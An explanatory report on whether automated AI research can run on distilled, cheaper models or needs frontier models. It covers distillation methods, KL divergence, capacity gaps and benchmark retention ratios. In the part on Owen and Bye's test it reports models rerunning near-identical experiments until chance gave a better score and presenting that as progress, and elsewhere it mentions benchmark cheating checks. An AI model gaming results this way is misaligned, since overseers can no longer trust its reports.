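# Whether automated AI research can run on distilled models or needs the frontier model

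## What is being asked, and why the answer matters

AI research automation means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work of improving AI, such as writing training code, running experiments, finding bugs and deciding what to try next. Until early 2025, people did almost all of this work. They now share it with agents, which are AI models that can run programs, read the output and work for hours on their own. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a July 2025 workshop on the subject at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that the leading AI companies already use their own best models to build better ones, often before releasing those models to the public.

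A developer's frontier model is its most capable model at a given time, whether or not it has been released. It is usually also the most expensive to run. Developers also have cheaper models that keep part of the frontier model's ability. Some of these are made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It is not yet clear whether automated AI research can run on the cheaper models or needs the frontier model. The evidence so far does little to settle this, because companies have used their best models for the research.

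The answer affects how fast AI improves. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which in turn produces more capable AI. The institute warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what new models can do, assess their risks and test safeguards. If distilled models are good enough to drive that loop, a developer can run far more of them on the same chips, and a company with fewer chips or a weaker model of its own could join in. If they are not, the supply of frontier models limits the loop's speed. Toner and colleagues report that the workshop's experts disagreed on whether progress would accelerate or level off, though they broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration is possible.

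### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model could learn more from its own failed attempts at a problem, a question somebody picked over a dozen others. The team designs an experiment by choosing which model to train, which problems to train it on, and what to compare it with. It writes the code, starts a training run that may take hours or weeks, and debugs when the run crashes or produces a number that makes no sense. It then reads the results, asks whether the gain is real or luck, and begins the next round of research by deciding whether to scale the idea up, change it or drop it.

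Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and choose among ideas. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs and fix the bugs. AI has taken on much more of the engineer's job than the scientist's.

Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*. The same Anthropic article describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little else. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with the two to three days that Anthropic said was normal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes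 a smaller sign of the same change at OpenAI. Several teams there used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

Even within engineering, the results are uneven. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's estimates from November, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Agents also did worse on longer tasks. In October, they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

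People still do most of the scientist's job. OpenAI used a list of more than sixty research tasks, drawn up by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, to sort the output of its researchers' agents into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). High-level planning made up a minimal share of that output. The AI Security Institute likewise says that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, although in some projects AI systems now propose and test their own ideas.

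In April 2026, Anthropic ran one such project, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves with correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, which is a large part of what makes research hard. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

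Two papers test whether AI can carry out the whole research cycle alone. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that goes from idea to finished paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a machine learning workshop, though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) sets a harder test. It asked two frontier models of mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. The better attempt reached 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Both models also reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the results as progress. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of it, so the difficulty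 was partly in carrying out an idea, not only in having one.

Overall, the acceleration is real but moderate. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These figures go out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure.

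### What it costs to train and run a model

The models in question are large language models. Harvard's Belfer Center describes them as learning from large bodies of text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, compares training to a loop that runs many times and adjusts the parameters slightly on each pass. Training happens once for each version of a model and takes an enormous amount of computing. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a little computing for every token, so the total grows with use.

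A model's size drives the cost of both training and running it. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, and about six for each token it trains on. But a headline parameter count is a poor guide to price, because many frontier models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. *Understanding AI* gives the example of a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them per token. By the rule of thumb, it does 64 billion operations per token instead of two trillion, about a thirtieth of the work.

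Distillation is one way to get a cheaper model. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. The student may learn from text the teacher generated, such as worked solutions to bugs, or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. Probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone, because they also show which other answers the teacher rated as likely. The student usually has fewer parameters, so it costs less to run, but it may lose some of the teacher's ability.

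An automated researcher uses two kinds of compute. Inference compute runs the researcher itself as it reads code, reasons and writes commands. Experiment compute runs the training and tests that the researcher orders. In Owen and Bye's test, each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for its experiments, equivalent to running one graphics chip for 125 days, in addition to the compute for its own reasoning. A cheap model reduces the cost of inference but not the cost of experiments, and a badly chosen experiment costs as much as a good one.

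AI research produces better methods, among other things, and the field tracks these improvements with a quantity called effective compute. This is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result without the improvements. If a new technique achieves in one month of training what used to take three, the developer has tripled its effective compute without adding hardware. Automated researchers could raise effective compute this way, which is why they appear in forecasts of fast AI progress.

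### Three things people call "the small model"

Discussions of cheap models often confuse distilled models with other kinds that have different strengths. A distilled model is trained on the frontier model's output. It may come close to the frontier model on the kinds of task it was trained on, but not necessarily on others.

When a company sells a smaller model alongside its best one, as Anthropic does with Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus, it may have distilled the smaller model, trained it separately at a smaller size, or done some of both. Developers often do not say which, and neither the model's place in the product line nor a low price is evidence either way.

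Last year's frontier model at today's price is another kind of cheap model. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model; by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had passed it on the company's test of research decisions. Opus 4.5 is behind because it is older, not because anyone shrank it. It can still do everything it could at release, and it gets cheaper to run only as chips and serving software improve. So a finding that an older frontier model handles long experiments well would not show that a newly distilled model does, even if the two cost the same. All of these models can safely be called "cheap", but "distilled" fits only where the maker has said so.

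### From a computing budget to a number of researchers

The attraction of cheap models comes down to one division:

number of automated researchers = inference compute ÷ cost of running one

The number of automated researchers a developer can run is its computing budget divided by the cost of each researcher over the same period. Suppose a developer budgets $6 million of computing a day for automated researchers, and each one costs $600 a day on the frontier model. The developer can run 10,000 of them. If a cheaper model can do the same work for $60 a day, it can run 100,000.

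Those dollar figures are only illustrative, but companies already spend heavily on inference for research. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the top bills at $23,000 a day in November. OpenAI's research agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor.

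If the cheap model needs three attempts where the frontier model needs one, a tenfold price advantage shrinks to a little over threefold. If it cannot do a task at all, running ten times as many copies may only produce more failures. The 100,000 researchers in the example also have no more chips for experiments than the 10,000 had, so each gets a tenth as much computing power. OpenAI already calls computing power a limit on progress and expects that it may matter more as other obstacles are removed.

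More cheap labor helps most where labor is scarce, but adding researchers doesn't speed up every part of research. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process that stays slow limits how much the whole can speed up. If AI took over 80% of the hours in a research project and finished them instantly, the remaining 20% would still limit the total speed-up to a factor of five. Anthropic's own numbers fit this. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet in August the company did not think its research was moving even twice as fast. Anthropic concedes that lines of code exaggerate productivity, but human review had also become a bottleneck.

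### Three possible answers

Cheap models may be enough to automate AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark argues that AI advances mostly through methodical engineering, in which people scale a system up, see what breaks, fix it and scale again. If a cheap model can do that work, a developer gains more from ten copies of it than from one copy of a frontier model whose extra ability is seldom needed.

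Automated AI research may instead need the frontier model. Even frontier models fell far short of a single human paper in Owen and Bye's test, so there is little room to use a weaker one. Poor judgment also wastes compute on experiments, and that waste can easily exceed what a developer saves on inference.

A mixture may be best, with a frontier model planning the work and judging the results while cheap models carry it out. The steps of the research cycle differ so much in difficulty that paying frontier prices for all of them looks wasteful, and Clark points out that coding products already let one agent supervise several others.

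## How a cheaper model is made from a frontier model

Distillation is the most direct way to turn a frontier model into a cheaper one. Distillation methods differ in how much access to the teacher model they need, how much they cost, and which of the teacher's abilities the student model learns. The last difference matters most for a model meant to do research.

A developer can distill at any stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model language and general knowledge from an enormous body of text. Mid-training continues on a smaller, carefully chosen collection, often with a large share of mathematics and code. Post-training shapes how the model behaves, for example how it follows instructions or works through a problem.

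### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The oldest procedure uses text that already exists, such as a web page or a code file. Both models process the same passage. At each position, each model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the difference.

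Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the token that actually came next:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss against the real text + α × loss against the teacher

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the teacher counts. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) generally got better students from a mixture than from the teacher's probabilities alone.

Matching probabilities requires the teacher's full output probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share. A developer distilling its own frontier model has those probabilities and can give the student the same vocabulary. Outsiders often have neither. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that the probabilities of proprietary models are often unavailable and that different model families split text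 into tokens differently.

### Training on what the teacher writes

The alternative is to train the student on text the teacher writes. Kajitsuka and colleagues describe the usual method. The developer collects problems with known answers and has the teacher write out its reasoning and an answer for each. The developer then discards the solutions that reach a wrong answer and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. For a research assistant, the problems might be broken training scripts, and a solution might count as correct if the repaired script runs.

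This method needs only text from the teacher, so a company can also use it to copy a rival's model. It works on any written record, including a frontier model's choices among research ideas, though whether the student learns the teacher's judgment that way is a separate question.

Later gains from distillation take more training data than early ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from an American AI company, reports training an 8-billion-parameter student model on 400,000 prompts with solutions from a larger model. The student reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% this way would have taken about two million prompts.

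A deeper problem for long tasks is that the student practices only on text the teacher wrote, so it never sees what to do after one of its own mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result about learning by imitation. If a student makes errors at a small rate ε when it follows the teacher's path, its total error over T steps can grow, in the worst case, in proportion to ε × T². Doubling the length of a task could then quadruple the total error, which matters for an agent that takes a great many steps while running experiments for a day.

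### Letting the student write and the teacher score

On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own attempts. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token the student chose. Training then makes the student less likely to choose a token again in the same context if the teacher gave it a lower probability than the student did, and more likely if the teacher gave it a higher one. The process repeats with a new attempt.

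Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It hardly penalized the final wrong answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is scored only on whether its final answers are right, would have marked the whole attempt as a failure without locating the mistake.

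Such detailed feedback saves a lot of compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites Alibaba's figures for one of its open Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% and used 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours. In Thinking Machines Lab's own replication, the student that had reached 60% got to 70% after about 150 training steps, using an estimated one-ninth to one-thirtieth of the compute that more fine-tuning on teacher solutions would have needed. That estimate depends on the two-million-prompt extrapolation.

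In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that the quality of the teacher's scores fell steadily as the student's attempt got longer, and that training became unstable at the late tokens first. A teacher may give little useful guidance after thousands of tokens that build on early mistakes it would never have made. Li and colleagues question whether on-policy distillation in its current form can extend to long-horizon tasks, which make up most AI research.

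### Why one objective spreads probability and the other concentrates it

All of these procedures need a measure of the distance between student and teacher. The standard one is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which comes in two directions:

forward KL = Σ q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) )

reverse KL = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here v is a token in the vocabulary, q(v) is the probability the teacher gives it after the text so far, and p(v) is the probability the student gives it. Σ is the sum over all tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. Both quantities are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL weights each mismatch by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's. Probability matching usually uses forward KL. Training on the teacher's text amounts to the same thing, because the text is sampled from the teacher's probabilities. On-policy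 distillation usually uses reverse KL.

The direction matters when the student cannot match the teacher perfectly. Suppose a training run has crashed and the next token names the cause, which could be the data, the memory or the network. The teacher assigns equal probability to data and memory, and almost none to the network. Suppose the student is too small to reproduce these probabilities and can learn only one of two approximations.

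| | data | memory | network | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Spread-out student | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated student | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Lower divergence is better, so training with forward KL produces the spread-out student. The concentrated student does worse because it gives "memory" a probability of only 0.05, while the teacher gives it 0.49. That token adds 0.49 × log(0.49 / 0.05), or about 1.12, and the other two terms bring the total down to 0.80. Training with reverse KL produces the concentrated student. The spread-out student does worse on this measure because it gives "network" a probability of 1/3, while the teacher gives it 0.02. That token adds 1/3 × log((1/3) / 0.02), or about 0.94.

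When debugging, the spread-out student would spend a third of its attempts on a cause the teacher had almost ruled out. The concentrated student would nearly always investigate a plausible cause, but ten copies running in parallel would mostly investigate the same one.

### Skill gets through more easily than facts

An assistant that debugs training runs needs knowledge, such as which setting controls which behavior, and the skill to combine that knowledge over many steps. An ordinary test score mixes the two. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, built an artificial task that separates them.

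Tang and Yang used random lookup tables as facts. Each table mapped pairs of digits to another digit with no rule behind it, so a model could only memorize it. The skill was combining lookups in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before. In a branching tree, the model has to work out separate branches, keep their results and combine them later. Tang and Yang taught a student 20 tables and how to follow chains, but withheld five tables and all the trees. They then trained one copy of the student on the missing tables and another on trees, and used these copies as teachers. Because the teachers were the same size as the student, a lack of capacity could not explain any failure to learn.

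They distilled each teacher back into the student with reverse KL and averaged the results over four base models. The student taught by the tree teacher solved 79.10% of problems on tree shapes that neither it nor its teacher had trained on, compared with 0.72% for a control. The student taught by the table teacher answered only 13.12% of single questions about the new tables and 0.54% of chains of those questions.

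The cause was the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability q of 0.98, while the student gives it a probability p of 0.001 and splits the rest between two wrong tokens. Under forward KL, a training step raises the right token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to q − p, which is 0.979. Under reverse KL, the increase is proportional to p × (log(q / p) + K), where K is the total reverse KL at that position. Because p is so small, this is only about 0.011, roughly ninety times smaller. Training therefore pushes the student away from its wrong answers but hardly toward the right one. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL and kept everything else the same, accuracy on the new tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10% in one model and from 32.95% to 94.10% in another.

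The pattern was similar on real questions, again with a teacher and student of the same size. A teacher trained on 809 facts from 2026 scored 84.55% on them, but its student scored only 9.64% after distillation, slightly below the 11.25% it started with. In mathematics, distillation raised a student's score on new competition problems from 17.41% to 23.88%, a gain of 13 problems out of 201 that closed only a quarter of the gap to the teacher. The evidence that distillation fails to pass on facts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it passes on skill, at least outside the artificial task.

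A research assistant made this way might learn how to isolate a change, rerun the job and compare the results, yet still not know about a bug in a new software release. This matters less if the assistant can look things up. Tang and Yang tested only memory, because they kept the tables out of the prompt. But an agent still has to think of what to look up. An assistant that had never learned of the debugging flag behind Anthropic's crashes, for example, would have to search longer.

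*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder imbalance with forward KL at an earlier stage of training. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on four trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more. Some runs used ordinary next-token prediction, and others also trained the model to match a larger teacher's probabilities. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and forward KL, the average score on reasoning tests was 36.1%, compared with 26.1% for ordinary training, but the score on factual recall was 29.0%, compared with 30.3%.

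Their explanation is that the teacher is more confident about some kinds of text than others. In mathematics, it usually puts most of its probability on one next token, which is usually right, but on facts it often spreads its probability over many tokens. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts about which the teacher was most confident, but only 5% of those about which it was least confident. The facts the student still had to learn were therefore mostly ones the teacher was unsure about. On the least certain facts, distillation pushed the student toward the right answer only about half as hard as training on the plain text would have.

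This also explains why forward KL restored factual learning in Tang and Yang's experiment but not here. Their teacher had memorized the new tables perfectly. Forward KL passes on facts that the teacher predicts with high confidence, and a frontier model may not predict the rare facts that obscure bugs depend on with high confidence.

He and colleagues reduced the loss by distilling only on the fifth of tokens where the teacher was most confident and training on the plain text for the rest. Reasoning rose to 44.7%, while recall was 29.3%. After identical post-training, the recall deficit disappeared. Losing a point of recall for such a large gain in reasoning is a good trade for a research assistant, but the student was tiny by current standards and the tests were mostly school-level mathematics and trivia.

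Developers can also teach the facts separately. Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on those documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. Training on a mixture of documents and chat data gave 36% and 79%. The company then ran on-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher, which raised the scores to 41% and 83%, though the assistant still got most of the questions about the documents wrong. An AI developer could use the same method to teach a model about its code and past experiments.

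### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A leading company's best available teacher is its frontier model, but beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, an effect called the capacity gap. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that as teachers improved, the students' probabilities moved further from the teachers', until the students could no longer make use of the improvement. They attribute this to a difference between teacher and student in the ability to learn, which depends on training data as well as size.

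Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 pairings of teacher and student on mathematics in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. Their smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored lower as the teacher grew, from 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher to 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. Larger students kept benefiting from larger teachers up to about their own size. In Lu and Liu's pre-training experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the best teacher on downstream tests was the same size as the student but trained on six times as much text. It improved the student's results by 4.3%, compared with 2.8% for an equally well-trained teacher of 8 billion parameters.

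These penalties are small and sometimes absent. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter student did about as well with a 4-billion-parameter teacher as with a 14-billion-parameter one. In such cases, using the larger teacher wastes money but does little harm.

What a teacher has learned can matter more than its size or score. Li and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already improved through reinforcement learning. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student but had not been through that reinforcement learning. After distillation, the student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. When they instead used teachers that had gained new abilities from further training, their students improved substantially. A frontier model is most useful as a teacher when it can do things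 that the cheap model's own training never covered.

Kajitsuka and colleagues doubt that the capacity gap matters much in practice. They accept that it exists but criticize earlier experiments with written reasoning on three grounds. Those experiments compared distilled students with each other, not with the same student before distillation. Some kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage on hard problems. Some used students larger than their teachers, which defeats the purpose of making a cheap model.

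An earlier mathematics experiment did not compare its distilled students with the same models before distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added that baseline, they found that distillation had made most of the students worse. The students were recent models that could already reason well, and copying a teacher's solutions often damaged that ability. A developer that distills its frontier model into an already capable cheap model needs to check for this damage first.

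They then ran a fairer comparison on 15 reasoning tasks where students had plenty of room to improve. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and eight of those still showed some sign of a capacity gap. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning instead of their size, only two of ten tasks showed any sign of a gap. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise choosing the stronger teacher when the difference in performance is large. That advice is sensible, but its clearest support comes from two tasks, and much of the stronger teacher's advantage came from supplying a larger number of correct solutions rather than better ones.

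It may also be possible to reduce the gap. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that limiting extreme values in the teacher's scores does so, and earlier researchers put a medium-sized model between the teacher and the student. But *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) says the cause of the gap in on-policy distillation is still poorly understood. Frontier models can also be several times larger than any teacher in these experiments, so the size of the penalty at that scale is uncertain.

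### Predicting the student before training it

Busbridge and colleagues turned the trade-off into a formula. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The student's loss S follows

S = T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on during distillation. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the experiments (this α has nothing to do with the mixing weight above). The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data, so a big enough student with enough data approaches its teacher. The factor g carries the capacity gap:

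g = T^(−c₀) × (1 + (T / (d × U))^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here U is the loss that the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of data, and c₀, c₁, d and f are more fitted constants. As the teacher improves, T falls but g rises. The student improves until the rise in g outweighs the fall in T, and then it gets worse. A larger student can benefit from a better teacher before reaching that point. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

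Distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or compute, after which ordinary training catches up. Training a teacher just to distill one student is not worth it, but a company with a frontier model is well placed to distill because it already has the teacher and uses it for other things.

Running the teacher can take more computing than training the student. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model needs a third as much computing to read a token as to train on it, so a teacher with ten times as many parameters as the student needs over three times as much computing to read the text as the student needs to train on it. A developer can save the teacher's probabilities and use them for several students, but cannot simply reuse them in on-policy distillation, because the student keeps writing new text.

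Busbridge and colleagues' formula covers prediction of ordinary web text. Bao and colleagues fitted a formula for on-policy distillation that predicts mathematics scores. It treats any teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's own size, which implies a ceiling on the student's score. At all five sizes they tried, a student with a teacher of its own size scored within half a point of what reinforcement learning on the student achieved. For the smallest student, the best of the larger teachers added only one point to the 39.8% that reinforcement learning gave. On this evidence, distillation gets a small model to its limit with little compute but does not raise that limit much.

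In the Qwen3 results, by contrast, distillation beat reinforcement learning by almost seven points. The findings may differ because the teams took reinforcement learning to different lengths, or because their teachers differed in how much they could add beyond what reinforcement learning achieved. If Bao and colleagues are right, a developer that wants a better cheap researcher will eventually have to pay for a larger model and give up some of the extra copies that made the cheap one attractive.

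## Measuring what the cheaper model has lost

A scaling formula can estimate how well a distilled model will predict text, but a developer choosing a model for AI research needs to know what it can do. The simplest measure is the retention ratio, which is the cheaper model's score divided by the frontier model's score on the same test. If the frontier model fixes 60 out of 100 bugs and the cheaper model fixes 45, the retention ratio is 75%.

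OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a family of three models, makes this comparison possible for AI research. Sol was the best model OpenAI had released at the time, Terra cost less, and Luna was the cheapest. OpenAI ran all three on the same tests, including several based on its own research work. Comparing Terra and Luna with Sol may understate what they lose relative to any stronger model OpenAI had in-house.

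At launch, a million output tokens cost $30 on Sol, $15 on Terra and $6 on Luna. A weaker model may write more tokens to finish a task, so a lower price per token doesn't always make the task cheaper. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that a task still cost about 50% less on Terra than on Sol, and about 80% less on Luna.

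| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | Terra retains | Luna retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 98% | 98% |
| Coding Agent Index | 80 | 77.4 | 74.6 | 97% | 93% |
| Research debugging | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 99% | 74% |
| RSI index | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 97% | 72% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 102% | 59% |
| KernelGen 1P | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 81% | 37% |
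| NanoGPT | 9.69 | 14.5 | 1.66 | 150% | 17% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.78 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 10% | 2% |

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The Coding Agent Index, also from Artificial Analysis, tests writing code, using a command line and working in real codebases. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. The RSI (recursive self-improvement) index combines several tests of AI research. Recursive self-improvement is an AI system's ability to improve itself.

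Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol and nearly matches it in the first two rows, but it scores a quarter lower on research debugging and nearly two-thirds lower on KernelGen. On the RSI index, it is about level with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship. Terra costs half as much as Sol, keeps 97% of its RSI index score and beats it on two of the research tests.

### What the research tests involve

The research tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, include a debugging test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The test also includes six auditing tasks that require the model to find misbehavior or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of faster research, because bugs waste compute and finding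 them mostly requires searching through a lot of information.

One bug is worth about 2.4 points, so Luna's 17.5-point deficit is about seven bugs and Terra's half-point deficit is less than one.

Trouble with long documents may explain part of Luna's deficit. In a separate test, models had to find the right one of eight similar items in a text of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Sol scored 91.5%, Terra 89.6% and Luna 41.3%. A model that can't reliably find details in a long text will struggle to trace a bug through a large codebase and pages of logs, although these scores alone cannot prove that this contributed to Luna's deficit.

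KernelGen 1P, a test of low-level programming, is the only one of the four research tests in the table where Terra falls clearly behind Sol. The model being tested has to write a kernel, a small program that carries out an AI model's arithmetic on a chip. The kernel must be correct and run faster than a baseline on OpenAI's own hardware. The model gets reference materials, a place to develop code and a set of tests. OpenAI notes that the hardware is unfamiliar to the model, so it has to reason from the materials. It gets no credit for shortcuts such as moving the work to another processor or manipulating the timer.

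In the NanoGPT test, the model gets one graphics chip and the code for training a small language model. It has to reach a target level of quality in less time than the original code takes:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

OpenAI sets negative scores to zero. Sol's 9.69% means it cut training time by about 10% on average, while Luna cut it by less than 2%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so even Terra scored only a fifth as much. OpenAI cautions that success here does not show that a model could design or operate a training run at frontier scale.

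PostTrainBench Lite covers post-training. The model has five hours and one chip to improve an open base model on a given benchmark, and it chooses the data and the training method itself. OpenAI uses 12 combinations of three base models and four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming and tool use. The score compares the result with a reference model that has already been trained to follow instructions:

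score = (trained model's result − base model's result) / (reference model's result − base model's result)

If the base model gets 20% on a benchmark and the reference model gets 60%, raising the base model to 40% closes half the gap and earns a score of 50%. A language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a score of zero if it finds any. Sol closed about half of the gap and Luna about 30%. OpenAI found that even Sol and Terra often settled on a narrow set of strategies and could not reliably carry out a full training plan across different models and goals.

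A plain average of these four tests gives 47.3 for Sol and 26.1 for Luna, which would put Luna's retention at 55%. The RSI index is not a plain average, and it puts retention at 72%. The way a developer combines its tests can therefore matter as much as the results, so the individual test scores are a safer guide than the index.

### When the ratio misleads

Losses are hard to see on a saturated test, where the best models get almost everything right. Luna retains 98% of Sol's score on GPQA Diamond, but it makes 43% more mistakes, getting 7.7% of the questions wrong compared with Sol's 5.4%.

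Ratios near zero have the opposite problem: they can exaggerate the loss. Luna's 17% on NanoGPT reflects a small difference in training time. If the original training run takes 100 minutes, the average scores imply that it would take about 90 minutes after Sol's changes and 98 after Luna's. Luna's 2% on ARC-AGI-3 is even less informative, because Sol failed almost all of that test too. A ratio this low mostly shows that the frontier model has begun to do something the cheaper model cannot do at all, not that the cheaper model is fifty times worse.

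Comparing odds reduces both distortions for tests that measure the share of problems solved. The odds are the number of successes per failure, or p / (1 − p), where p is the share solved. On research debugging, Sol's odds are 68.3 / 31.7, or 2.15, and Luna's are 50.8 / 49.2, or 1.03, so Luna's odds are 48% of Sol's.

| Test | Sol | Luna | Retention ratio | Share of Sol's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
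| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 64.6 | 62.7 | 97% | 92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 88.8 | 84.7 | 95% | 70% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.6 | 92.3 | 98% | 68% |
| Research debugging | 68.3 | 50.8 | 74% | 48% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0 | 58.5 | 70% | 29% |
| Capture-the-flag (hacking) | 96.7 | 85.2 | 88% | 20% |

Luna did better on the hacking challenges than on research debugging by the retention ratio, but the hacking challenges were its worst result in the table by the odds, because it failed more than four times as often as Sol. The odds still show Luna doing clearly worse on research debugging than on ordinary coding, so the main finding about Luna holds. However, odds cannot be applied to a score like NanoGPT's, which measures time saved, and they become unstable when a model solves nearly everything or nearly nothing.

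Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does on a problem before answering, also complicates the comparison. OpenAI's system card plots results at several effort levels, so comparing each model's best score may mean comparing a short attempt with a longer, more expensive one. Time limits matter too. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Sol scored 24.9% with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours. Luna's 12.4% is half of the first figure but only 37% of the second. On PostTrainBench Lite, models working at higher effort sometimes scored lower because they tailored their training too narrowly to the benchmark. The fairest comparison gives both models the same budget of money or time for each task.

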